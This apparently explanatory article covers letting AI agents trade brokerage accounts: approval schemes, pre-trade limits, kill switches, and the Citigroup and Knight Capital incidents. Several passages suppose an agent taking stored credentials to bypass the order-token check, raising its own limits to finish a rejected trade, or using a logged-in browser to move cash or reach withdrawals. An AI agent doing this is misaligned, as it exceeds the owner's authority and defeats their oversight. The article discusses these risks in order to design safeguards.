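The client must first complete at least ten trades over two weeks in which the AI drafts each order and the client approves it. Each trade must be worth at least $100, according to Inskip, so the minimum trial involves $1,000 of orders, a thousandth of the account in the running example. The trial lets the client see how the agent interprets instructions and may reveal repeated errors in quantities, but ten trades are too few to show whether the agent invests well. Interactive Brokers plans to let clients take an eligibility test instead, which would provide no evidence about the agent.

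After the announcement, the company still described the service as "planned" for eligible clients in parts of its documentation, and the service was not open to new customers of its British subsidiary. An owner would need to check whether the option appears in their account.

### Approving each trade or a whole strategy

An agent can prepare orders and leave the final decision to a person. According to Inskip, the server that Webull hosts has held each order since 29 September until the customer confirms it in Webull. TradeStation also requires confirmation of every order. With the version of Webull's server that customers run on their own computers, the agent can send orders without confirmation. That version comes with limits of $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order, and customers can restrict trading to companies they choose.

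Robinhood turns trade approvals on by default for agents that customers create inside its own app. For outside agents that connect through MCP, Inskip found that approvals were off by default and that the setting was not yet available to every customer. This is odd, since Robinhood knows less about the outside agents.

Public offers a service in which the customer describes a strategy, approves it once and lets it run. Inskip reports that Public doesn't alert the customer before a transaction or wait for confirmation, and that customers couldn't set a dollar cap on the agent.

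Approving every trade gives the owner a chance to stop each mistake, but the agent can't act while the owner is asleep. This matters if the strategy depends on selling quickly when a price falls. Approving the strategy instead avoids this delay and the risk that the owner will approve trades carelessly, but the protection then depends on how many decisions the strategy leaves to the agent.

One of Robinhood's sample instructions tells the agent to buy $100 of a particular share whenever its price drops by at least two percent in a day. An owner who gives this instruction has approved something quite close to a fixed-rule algorithm. If the agent follows it correctly and buys no more than once a day, it will spend at most about $25,000 in a year.

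The other instruction is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". This leaves the agent to decide which shares to buy, how many and at what price. Little-known shares are often thinly traded, so a large order can push up the price the owner pays. Both instructions need only one approval, but the second gives the agent most of a portfolio manager's discretion. An owner who wants to approve a strategy should at least name the permitted investments and the largest amount the agent may put into each.

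### What tastytrade's token proves

tastytrade, a broker that specialises in options and futures, has a check that is easy to mistake for human approval. Its MCP server offers 84 tools, most of which only read information. Five submit or change orders, and tastytrade's *MCP Server* explains that these work only with a confirmation token.

To get a token, the agent sends the complete order to a preview tool, which checks the order without placing it. If the agent previews a purchase of 1,000 shares at $50, for example, the server returns the results and a token. The server ties this token to a hash of the order, a short code calculated from the order's details that changes if any of them changes.

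The agent then has 60 seconds to submit the order with the token, which works only once. The server recalculates the hash from the submitted order. If the agent previewed one share but submitted 1,000, the hashes don't match and the server rejects the order.

This prevents an expensive kind of mistake, but no person has to take part. The agent can request the token and use it while the owner sleeps. The token proves that the order sent is the one previewed, but not that anyone agreed to the order or even saw it. According to Inskip, tastytrade acknowledges in its documentation that the token isn't human approval.

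An agent can also pass the check twice for the same purchase, because each order matches its own preview. tastytrade's *Agent Quickstart* warns developers that the broker doesn't detect repeated submissions. If a network fault stops the broker's reply from reaching the agent, the agent may assume its order failed, run a new preview, obtain a new token and buy another 1,000 shares.

The two tools that cancel orders need no token. This is sensible when the owner wants to stop a purchase quickly, but a waiting order may be meant to limit a loss. If the owner has placed an order to sell the 1,000 shares should they fall to $45, an agent that cancels it increases the owner's risk without buying anything.

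tastytrade's own descriptions of human control don't agree. Its launch announcement says that "the account owner must confirm every trade", while its developer documentation allows for "automated or unattended trading". The announcement from tastytrade also explains that the AI application asks for permission when it first uses a tool, and that the customer can approve once or allow the tool from then on. Whether a person reviews an order can therefore depend on settings in software that the broker doesn't control.

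An agent might also bypass the server's checks, because customers run tastytrade's server on their own computers, with their login credentials in its settings. An agent that can read files and run commands on the same computer, as coding agents often can, might find those credentials and send orders directly to the broker. Orders sent this way can also be previewed, but the agent can skip that step. The quickstart guide tells agents to get "explicit human approval" before trading with real money, but this has the same weakness as an instruction in the agent's prompt.

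The agent might also change the server's default limit, which caps an order's effect on buying power at $50,000. The owner can rely on these checks only if the agent cannot access the server's settings and credentials.

A token could prove the owner's approval if the broker issued it only after the owner did something the agent couldn't do, such as pressing a button on a phone the agent can't access. Confirmation in the broker's own app comes close to this, as long as the agent can't operate the app.

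The table shows where the agent trades and what happens before an order reaches the market, according to the brokers' and Inskip's product descriptions from autumn 2026.

| Product | Where the agent trades | Approval before an order |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers, standard | Existing account, through drafts | Client submits each order |
| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | Separate partition that the client funds with cash | None for each order |
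| Robinhood, outside agents | Separate account | None, unless the customer turns approvals on |
| Webull, server on the customer's computer | Main account | None, within limits on each order |
| Public, strategy agents | Dedicated account optional | Customer approves the strategy once |
| tastytrade | Any account the credentials can reach | Agent obtains its own token |

### Agents that use the broker's website

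All these arrangements depend on the agent reaching the account through the MCP server. Some AI agents can instead operate a web browser by reading the screen, clicking and typing. If the owner is logged in to the broker's website in that browser, the agent can use the owner's session.

Interactive Brokers warns that customers who link an AI provider, "including browser-based and similar agents", give it full control of the account, "without any controls or limits". This makes sense as a warning about agents that use the website in the customer's place. Although its wording covers every linked provider, it can't apply to all of them, because the sentence before it describes limits on what linked agents can trade and how quickly.

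Through the website, such an agent could open the "AI Instructions" tab and submit its own drafts. It could also move more cash into the partition it trades from. Unless a security code stops it, it could use the withdrawals page, which it can't access through the MCP server.

The same AI model can have narrow authority through one connection and nearly all the owner's authority through another. An owner who has set up a separate account and a restricted list of tools should also make sure the agent never uses a browser logged in to their brokerage account. The safest way to do this is to run the agent on a computer the owner doesn't use for banking or investing.

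### Who pays for a mistake

The brokers' terms make the customer responsible for an agent's trades. Robinhood tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours" when an agent places their orders, and that they assume all the risk. Interactive Brokers makes clients responsible for every order their account submits. tastytrade does the same and expressly includes unattended trading.

Suppose the owner tells the agent to reduce the account's holding of a company to 1,000 shares, and it sells 1,000 shares instead. If the price then rises and the owner misses a $20,000 gain, the owner bears that loss under these terms. A human manager who ignored a written mandate might have to compensate the client, but here the broker treats the owner as the person making the investment decisions, so there is no manager to hold responsible. Whether the AI's developer owes the owner anything depends on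 a different contract.

Robinhood says its support staff can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did, and can help resolve disputes. That could help establish what went wrong, but it isn't a promise to compensate the customer. The company also says it doesn't "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents.

FINRA raised concerns about agents before most of these products existed. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) included a new section on generative AI, and on 27 January 2026 it published separate observations on agents, which Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) summarises. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* warns that agents may exceed their authority, act without human approval, or reason in so many steps that people struggle to trace a result. It adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge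 of human employees.

A separate account partly addresses the problem of authority, because the agent can't trade anywhere else, but it doesn't explain the agent's trades. Robinhood shows customers a live feed of their agent's activity, and tastytrade labels orders that come through its server, so an owner can see which trades the agent made. The reasons for those trades stay in the AI application, if it keeps them. According to The Decoder, FINRA advises brokers to track what agents do and to decide where human oversight is needed.

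On 23 June 2026, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee published a letter to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. They asked what protections investors had and whether existing law was sufficient, and requested a written response by 31 July, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). They also worried that many investors using similar models might make the same trades at once, increasing price volatility.

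Several of the letter's 13 questions were about how brokers describe the agents. Robinhood calls them third-party tools, and the lawmakers feared that this label could let brokers avoid their normal duties to investors, according to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* The label is partly accurate, because the customer chooses the model and writes its instructions, and the broker may know neither. A broker that had to pay for every bad investment would be insuring decisions it had no part in.

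The broker decides which tools the agent gets, whether approvals are on by default and which orders its systems will reject. A broker that lets an agent buy $500,000 of a thinly traded share in a single order has made a choice about its own software, whoever supplied the agent. It would be reasonable to hold brokers responsible for those choices while leaving ordinary investment losses with the account owner.

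The lawmakers urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology. The agency had withdrawn both that proposal and its custody proposal on the same day in June 2025.

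## Setting the limits checked before each order

Since 2011, Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, has required American brokers to run automatic checks on customers' orders (SEC, 2010). It applies to brokers that can trade securities directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system, a privately run market that matches buyers with sellers.

Pre-trade limits are rules that software applies before an order reaches the market. The broker's software must reject any order that would take the customer past a preset credit limit or, when the broker trades for itself, past a limit on its own capital. It must also stop orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is far out of line or because they seem to repeat an earlier order. Finally, it must block orders for securities the customer is not allowed to trade, and keep unauthorised people and accounts off the trading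 system.

The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control". It can use another company's software, but the customer can't adjust the settings. The broker may assign certain checks to another registered broker that is better placed to carry them out, but not to a customer who is simply an investor or, therefore, to that investor's AI agent.

The SEC was especially worried about brokers that had stopped checking orders. They let large customers, such as hedge funds, use the broker's identification code to send orders straight to an exchange, bypassing the broker's systems. Traders called this "naked" or unfiltered access, and customers liked it because it was fast. The broker was legally responsible for every trade but might not know the trades were happening. Some brokers took customers' word that they had their own controls.

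To show the danger, the SEC imagined a faulty program that sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A person watching a screen could easily take that long to react, so the SEC required automatic checks before each order, which ended unfiltered access.

The SEC rejected one firm's suggestion that brokers count only completed trades towards a customer's limit, because orders can pile up very quickly. Suppose an agent may hold up to $100,000 of any one company and sends ten orders, each to buy $20,000 of the same share at slightly below the current price. Nothing trades at first, so software that counts only completed trades will pass all ten, and a small fall in the price could then leave the agent with $200,000 of the share. The software would reject the sixth order if it counted orders as they arrived. The SEC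 does let brokers count orders that are unlikely to trade at less than their full value, as long as they keep testing the model they use to set the discount.

An owner shouldn't rely on this rule alone, because it is meant mainly to protect brokers and markets. The running example is a cash account, so a broker might reasonably set the limit at the full $1 million. According to a Mondaq summary of answers the SEC's staff published in 2014, the credit limit needs to cover only orders sent to exchanges and alternative trading systems, not those sent to market makers outside them. The rule doesn't cover futures contracts either.

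Some brokers also fail to comply. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists recent failings, including limits that made no sense for the broker's business and limits that brokers let an exchange choose for them.

### The European rules

The EU's equivalent, known as RTS 6, is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Britain kept it after leaving the EU. The American rule describes the results a broker's checks must achieve, while Article 15 of RTS 6, *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, names the checks.

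Investment firms that use algorithms must cap the value of each order and the number of shares in it. They must also set price collars, which block orders priced too far from a reference price. Finally, they must limit how many messages they send, counting new orders, changes and cancellations. Without this limit, a faulty program could flood an exchange with orders that it cancels before they trade.

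Firms must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat itself. When it reaches the limit, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Trading venues have to run their own collars and caps on order size under a separate article, the FCA's *Pre-trade and post-trade controls*. (The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, regulates financial firms' conduct in Britain.)

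Recent changes have come as guidance. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which isn't binding, sets out what national regulators should look for. It followed a review of firms' controls that regulators began after a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022.

ESMA asks firms to consider the full range of possible trading signals, including those from generative AI, when setting their limits. This is difficult because an AI model might respond to the same news differently on two occasions, so its past orders are a poor guide to the worst order it could send. With a fixed-rule algorithm, a programmer can often work out the largest possible order by reading the code. ESMA also suggests that firms consider retesting a system after retraining its model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change.

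ESMA places more responsibility on the executing firm than the American brokers' terms do. If an investment firm executes an order generated by another market participant's algorithm, the investment firm must ensure that the order complies with RTS 6. A European broker that connected customers' AI agents would therefore have difficulty treating the controls as the customer's responsibility.

In Britain, the FCA published a review of trading firms' controls in August 2025. The review added no rules, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. CMS reports that most firms understood their obligations but their compliance varied significantly.

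### Which mistake each limit catches

The owner of the $1 million account can choose much tighter limits than a broker needs for its own protection. The table gives a possible set.

| Limit | Setting | A mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Order value | $20,000 | An extra zero in the quantity |
| Position size | $100,000 in one company | Small purchases that add up to a large holding |
| Gross exposure | $1 million | Large bets in both directions |
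| Net exposure | $1 million | Too large a bet that prices will rise |
| Daily loss | $20,000 | Many small losses in one day |
| Order rate | 60 an hour, one a minute | A loop that keeps sending the same order |
| Price collar | 3 percent from the reference price | A misplaced decimal point in the price |
| Permitted instruments | A list of large listed companies | Buying the wrong company, or an option instead of a share |

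A trading system needs several limits because an order can pass one check and fail another. In an SEC example, someone means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a cap on order value would allow both or block both. A price collar would reject the mistaken one.

A list of permitted instruments can catch an order for the wrong company even when its size and price are sensible. In March 2020 the SEC suspended trading in Zoom Technologies, a tiny company, partly because investors were confusing it with the video-call firm Zoom. An agent could make the same mistake.

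Gross exposure is the value of the shares an account owns plus the value of those it has sold short, and net exposure is the first value minus the second. An account that owns $600,000 of shares and has sold short $500,000 has a gross exposure of $1.1 million and a net exposure of $100,000. If the shares it owns fall by 10 percent and the shares it has sold short rise by 10 percent, it loses $110,000, which is more than its net exposure. In the example account, the agent can't sell short, so the two figures are the same. Setting both limits at $800,000 would keep $200,000 in cash.

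A limit can apply to each order separately or to a running total, and an agent needs both kinds. Traders often split a large order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders before sending it to market. If the software checks only the child orders, a parent order that is far too large can get through because each child looks normal. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the parent, each child and the running total of the children.

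Price collars have a similar weakness if the reference price is the last trade. With a 3 percent collar, the agent could buy a thinly traded share at $51.50 when the last price was $50. That purchase becomes the new last trade, so the agent can now pay $53.05. By the fifth purchase it could pay about $57.96, nearly 16 percent above the starting price, without any single order breaking the collar. RTS 6 deals with this by requiring collars over a period of time as well as for each order. FINRA similarly recommends judging a series of child orders against the price at the time of the first.

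### A faulty agent in the $1 million account

Suppose a fault makes the agent repeatedly buy a stock at 3 percent above its reference price of $50 and sell it at 3 percent below. The broker values orders at the reference price, so the $20,000 cap allows 400 shares. The agent pays $51.50 a share and sells at $48.50, losing $3 a share, or $1,200 on each round trip.

Every order is within the limits on price, size and position. After 16 round trips the agent has lost $19,200, and the 17th takes the loss to $20,400. The daily loss limit then blocks any more orders. At one order a minute, the 17 purchases and 17 sales take about 34 minutes.

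This result depends on how the limits are defined. If the broker valued orders at the agent's own price of $51.50, the cap would allow only 388 shares and the agent would need an 18th round trip to reach the loss limit. If the rate limit were 60 orders an hour with no minimum gap between them, the agent could send all 34 orders in a few seconds.

Without the daily loss limit, the agent would keep trading until it ran out of cash. Sales take a day to settle, so if the broker let it spend only settled cash, it could make 48 purchases before its $1 million ran out, and it would lose $57,600. The next morning, the money from its sales would arrive and it could start again. After five days, it would have lost more than a quarter of the account.

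The owner would still lose $102,000 in five days if the loss limit reset itself every morning and nobody checked. A safer design copies the European rule for repeated strategies and keeps the agent switched off until a person turns it back on.

If the owner removed the cap on order value, the agent could trade $100,000 at a time, the most it may hold in one company. It would lose $3,000 on each purchase and each sale, and exceed the loss limit on its seventh order. The total loss would be about the same, at $21,000, but the owner would have seven minutes to notice instead of 34. The agent would also still hold $100,000 of the company's shares when the limit stopped it.

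Removing the position limit as well would let the agent spend the whole account on one purchase. It would overpay by about $29,000, and the loss limit couldn't prevent this because it measures losses only after they happen.

A position limit also protects the owner when the agent pays fair prices. Without one, an agent that bought $20,000 of the same share every minute would put the whole account into one company in 50 minutes. If bad news then cut the share price by 30 percent overnight, the owner would lose $300,000, compared with $30,000 under the limit. The daily loss limit would help little here, because blocking orders doesn't undo a fall in price.

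The order rate matters most when other checks are slow. An agent sending ten orders a second would make its 17 round trips in under four seconds. If the broker updated the day's loss only once a minute, the agent could make all 48 round trips before the next update and lose $57,600, nearly three times the limit.

Without a price collar, the agent could offer $100 for a $50 share and lose $20,000 on a single order for 400 shares. It could also spend $20,000 on options that cost $1 a share if there were no list of permitted instruments. Those options could be worthless by the end of the week, and the order cap would count only the $20,000 spent on them, even though they would give the agent the right to buy 20,000 shares, worth $1 million at $50 each.

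Tight limits also stop good trades. If the account is fully invested and the whole market falls by 2 percent, the agent reaches its loss limit without having made a mistake. If a company reports fraud and its shares drop by 10 percent, a collar based on the previous day's price will block a sensible sale. A collar based on current prices avoids this problem but is easier to shift by moving the market price. The owner has to decide whether blocking good trades or allowing bad ones would cost more, and can check how often each limit has blocked an order to help judge whether it is set correctly.

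### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares and instead created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's systems stopped most of it, but the bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares. Two British regulators investigated, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the morning almost minute by minute.

The trader was selling a basket of 349 shares that tracked an index. The order form had separate fields for the basket's value in dollars and the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each worth about $7,700.

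The trader checked one figure on the screen to confirm the basket's value. The data feed for that figure wasn't working, so the software used a price of minus one and showed a value of minus 58,000,000. The trader expected the number 58,000,000, and a minus sign was normal for a sale.

The software then showed 711 warnings in a single window, with only 18 visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the others were soft blocks, which a trader can override (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks at once without scrolling through the list.

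Of the 349 orders, the hard blocks stopped 58, worth $248 billion in total. The blocks applied to each company's shares separately, with a maximum of $2 billion per order. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. No hard block applied to the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, but the bank had never installed it in London.

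A soft block on the total was set at $100 million. Because of the missing data, it displayed only a message that the software couldn't find the total. A final window showed the correct figure of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked "OK".

After a few more rejections, $189 billion of orders reached an algorithm that was supposed to sell them gradually through the day. Controls in that system suspended 242 of the orders during trading. One control, meant to suspend trading in any share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived, suspended only eight orders. Citigroup had loosened that control's limit from 5 percent to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

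The people monitoring the trades didn't catch the error either. The usual team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. The trader noticed the problem after about 11 minutes and cancelled the orders three minutes later. By then, a broad index of European shares had fallen just over 4 percent. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

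The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup added one 11 days later, at $4 billion, and cut the maximum for each company from $2 billion to $250 million. The new total limit is still about 69 times what the trader meant to sell. If a trader accidentally added one zero, the resulting $580 million basket could stay under that limit, and the trader would again depend on warnings. A large trading desk may need that much room, but the agent in the $1 million account doesn't, so its owner can set hard blocks much closer to its normal trades.

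Soft blocks are useful only if someone considers the order before letting it through. ESMA recommends requiring the trader to take an active step, such as retyping the order, before it can go ahead. An AI agent could retype an order instantly, so this step would add little protection. A soft block on an agent should instead hold the order until a person approves it, and the owner should set the threshold high enough that this happens rarely.

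### Who may change the limits

An agent has bounded execution rights when it can trade only within limits that it can't change. If it could change them, they wouldn't constrain it. A case at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades with computer models, shows the risk of letting people alter the settings of systems they are supposed to work within.

In January 2025 the SEC found that Two Sigma's staff knew by March 2019 about weaknesses in how the firm protected its models, but that the firm didn't deal with them until August 2023. Meanwhile, a researcher made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

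In September 2025, the SEC charged the researcher, Jian Wu, with fraud (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). The SEC alleges that Wu secretly altered at least 14 models so that they largely copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while telling the firm the forecasts were original. Wu allegedly received millions of dollars in extra pay as a result. The changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts it hadn't intended and cost some clients at least $165 million, which the firm repaid.

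These were settings for choosing investments, not pre-trade limits, but the same danger applies to both. Someone whose pay depends on a system has a reason to adjust it, and Two Sigma hadn't stopped Wu from doing so. An AI agent has no salary, but it may be told to complete a trade. If the broker rejects the order and the agent can edit the limit, it could change the limit to finish the task.

Regulators expect someone other than the trader to control hard blocks. Under RTS 6, a firm can submit a blocked order only if its risk managers check it and a designated person authorises it. The exception must be temporary and apply to one specific trade. ESMA adds that traders shouldn't be able to get round a block by splitting the order.

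American brokers may raise a limit after a customer has reached it, but the SEC's staff expect them to record the reason. FINRA has found brokers that changed limits during the day without approval, or that raised them temporarily without a procedure for restoring the old ones. The owner of the $1 million account could let the agent request a higher limit but require a person to approve it from a separate login, and could have the old limit return automatically at the end of the day.

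The SEC's staff warned brokers against keeping their controls on a customer's premises, where tampering is harder to rule out. The same concern applies to limits that run on the agent's computer, as they do with some retail brokers' connections.

A new limit has to apply to orders already in the queue. Suppose the agent gets approval for a $20,000 order at 11:59, and at noon the owner cuts the cap to $5,000 because the market has become volatile. If the software treats the queued order as approved, it will go through for the full $20,000.

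*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this. The owner sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do, and software can lower or restore the agent's limits beneath that ceiling as conditions change. Each set of limits has a version number, and every approved order carries the number under which it was approved. If the limits change before the order is sent, the numbers no longer match and the software rejects the order. The agent then has to apply again under the new limits. In Shajari's test with a simulated broker, the software rejected out-of-date orders. With a real broker, the check would have to run immediately before the order goes to the market, since an order already sent can still trade at the old size.

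## Stopping the agent and handling what it leaves behind

Pre-trade limits reject individual orders, but an agent can stay within all of them and still need to be stopped, for example because it is acting on a fake news story or because the owner no longer understands its trades. The usual remedy is a kill switch, a control outside the agent that blocks new orders and typically cancels open ones. But people use the term for several different actions, so an owner may take one and believe they have taken another.

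### Five ways to stop an agent

Suppose the owner decides at 11 a.m. to stop the agent in the $1 million account. The account's holdings include 1,000 shares of a company, priced at $50 each. Two orders are waiting at the broker. One will buy $20,000 of a second company's shares if their price dips. The other is a stop order that will sell the 1,000 shares if their price falls to $45.

Blocking new orders prevents the agent from starting more trades, but both waiting orders can still execute. If the second company's share price dips at noon, the account buys another $20,000 of shares an hour after the owner stopped the agent.

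Cancelling the open orders prevents that purchase, but it also removes the stop order, which would have limited the loss on the 1,000 shares to roughly $5,000. If the shares then fall to $35, the owner loses $15,000. CrossTrade's *How to Cancel NinjaTrader Orders with an AI Agent*, a guide from a company that connects AI agents to trading software, also warns that cancelling orders can remove this protection and advises users to check their positions after every cancellation.

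Revoking the agent's login cuts its connection but may not affect orders the broker has already accepted. Interactive Brokers, for example, doesn't automatically cancel pending or partly filled orders when access is revoked. Orders that autonomous agents place there expire at the end of the day, so a pending purchase can't carry over to the next day. Protective stop orders expire too, so the agent has to place them again each morning. If the owner revokes its access on Monday, the shares have no protection on Tuesday unless a person places a new stop order.

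Closing the positions turns the shares into cash, which ends the market risk. But it takes time and costs money, and there may be nothing wrong with shares the agent bought before it started misbehaving.

The owner can instead hand the positions to a person, who keeps the shares and takes over the decisions. That person needs to know why the agent bought the shares, so the owner should save the agent's record of its reasoning before closing the AI application.

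The broker, the exchange and the clearing firm can also take some of these actions. The clearing firm is a clearing house member that guarantees other firms' trades.

| Act | Who can do it | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking new orders | Broker, clearing firm or exchange | Waiting orders and all positions |
| Cancelling open orders | Owner, broker, clearing firm or exchange | Positions, possibly without their stop orders |
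| Revoking the login | Owner or broker | Positions, often waiting orders, and any other login the agent has |
| Closing positions | Owner, or the broker if a margin account falls short | Trading costs, and sometimes half of a hedge |
| Handing positions to a person | Owner | All the market risk, under new management |

### Switches at brokers and exchanges

Article 12 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires European investment firms that use algorithms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues, including orders from clients. The firms must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, because otherwise they could stop one faulty algorithm only by stopping all their trading.

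ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm with several trading systems can use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of a single kill button, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, at once.

Article 12 covers only cancellation. Article 14 requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to have another way to manage its outstanding orders and positions. If an outside company supplies the algorithm, ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend or end trading without that company's consent or help.

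*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires European trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders when the member's own systems can't and it asks the venue to do so, when the orders are mistaken duplicates, or after a suspension.

CME Group runs several large exchanges in the United States for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Its *Kill Switch* blocks a customer's new orders in less than a second, but it can take longer to cancel orders that are already waiting. It doesn't cancel waiting orders while a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before the market opens. It also rejects every message from the blocked customer except those that keep the connection alive, so someone who urgently needs to trade to reduce risk has to find another route.

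Under CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch*, risk administrators at the firm that executes the trades, at its clearing firm and at CME can use the kill switch, but the owner of the trading account can't. Each can lift only the block set at its own level, so an executing firm can't lift its clearing firm's block. A clearing firm's block applies only on the exchanges where that firm clears the trades.

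At the futures exchange run by Cboe, another American company, cancelling open orders is an optional part of the kill switch, according to Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*. The block lasts until the firm contacts the exchange to have it lifted or the system restarts for the next trading session. An agent stopped only in this way could therefore start trading again without anyone deciding that it should.

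Another tool, cancel-on-disconnect, cancels orders when an agent goes silent because its computer or network has failed. Each connected system sends the exchange regular messages, called heartbeats. Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* describes cancelling a firm's orders after two heartbeat intervals with no message, which takes at least ten seconds. Orders that last beyond the day stay open unless the firm has chosen to include them.

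CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* always leaves those longer-lasting orders in place, and a normal logout doesn't trigger it, so an agent that crashes will have its day orders cancelled, while one that logs out properly will leave them working. According to CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)*, if CME disconnects a customer whose system is causing trouble, the customer's orders stay active unless cancel-on-disconnect is switched on.

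### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems began buying and selling shares by mistake, and the firm took about 45 minutes to stop it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

Knight had written new code for its router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. It intended the code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

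Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. When orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server, that server sent small orders to the market continuously, no matter how many shares it had already traded.

Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

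After the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the system was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It ultimately lost more than $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran.

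The trades had been accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight's unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount, but the limit wasn't connected to the firm's overall capital limits or to any software that could block orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen when the market opened, but the screen didn't show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these were coming from.

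One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they reached a profit-and-loss limit. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If they had disconnected the router before looking for the fault, their mistaken repair would not have added to the losses.

### Half a hedge

Disconnecting an agent leaves its positions open, and some positions are safe only in combination with others. The cash account in the running example can't sell short, so suppose the owner has opened a margin account for the agent instead. The account holds $500,000 of shares, and the agent has sold short $500,000 of a fund that tracks the whole market. The agent expects the shares to do better than the market and uses the short position to hedge against a general fall. If the shares and the fund both rise by 4 percent,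 the account gains $20,000 on the shares and loses $20,000 on the short position.

Blocking the agent's orders is a safe first step because it leaves both sides of the hedged position in place, but nobody is then adjusting the hedge. If the shares rise by 10 percent over two weeks and the fund by 4 percent, the account holds $550,000 of shares against a short position of $520,000, and the extra $30,000 is exposed to the market. That is tolerable for a while, but a person needs to respond promptly if the broker demands more money or the lender demands the return of the borrowed fund shares.

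A worried owner might instead sell all the shares and forget the short position. If the market then rises by 4 percent, the account loses about $20,000, which equals the agent's daily loss limit. The owner now needs to buy back the fund to close the short position, but the broker will reject that order if the loss limit blocks the whole account and not just the agent's login.

Closing both sides in small steps is safer. The account's existing limits are $20,000 an order and one order a minute, so closing everything takes 25 sales and 25 purchases, or about 50 minutes. If the owner makes all the sales first, the account has an unhedged short position of $500,000 halfway through. If the owner alternates sales and purchases, the gap between the two sides never exceeds about $20,000, and a 4 percent rise in prices costs about $800.

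### A stopping procedure

Some triggers should stop the agent automatically, including a daily loss limit, a long silence from the agent, and a mismatch between the orders it reports and those the broker receives. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it.

Other triggers depend on judgement, such as a trade that nobody can explain or a suspicion that someone has hijacked the agent. The owner should name at least two people who may stop the agent on suspicion alone, without finding the cause first. (A few months of poor returns call for a different response, which is to reduce the agent's capital.)

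Whoever acts can then follow these steps:

1. Block the agent's orders at the broker, and make sure a person can still trade in the account. If the broker has no such block, revoke the agent's access.
2. Get the list of open orders and positions from the broker, since the agent's own list may be wrong.
3. Cancel the orders that would add risk. Keep stop orders until a person has decided what should replace them.
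4. Revoke every login the agent has, then check the positions again, because an order can trade while the cancellation is on its way.
5. Put one person in charge of the positions. That person decides whether to hold, hedge or close them, and closes the two sides of a hedge together.
6. Let the agent restart only after someone has found the cause and a second person has checked the repair.

The block comes before the cancellations because an agent that notices a missing order may send it again. If there is no time to work out which orders are protective, it is usually better to cancel them all and re-enter the stop orders by hand.

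The investigation should look beyond the fault that triggered the alert. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse in the market, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

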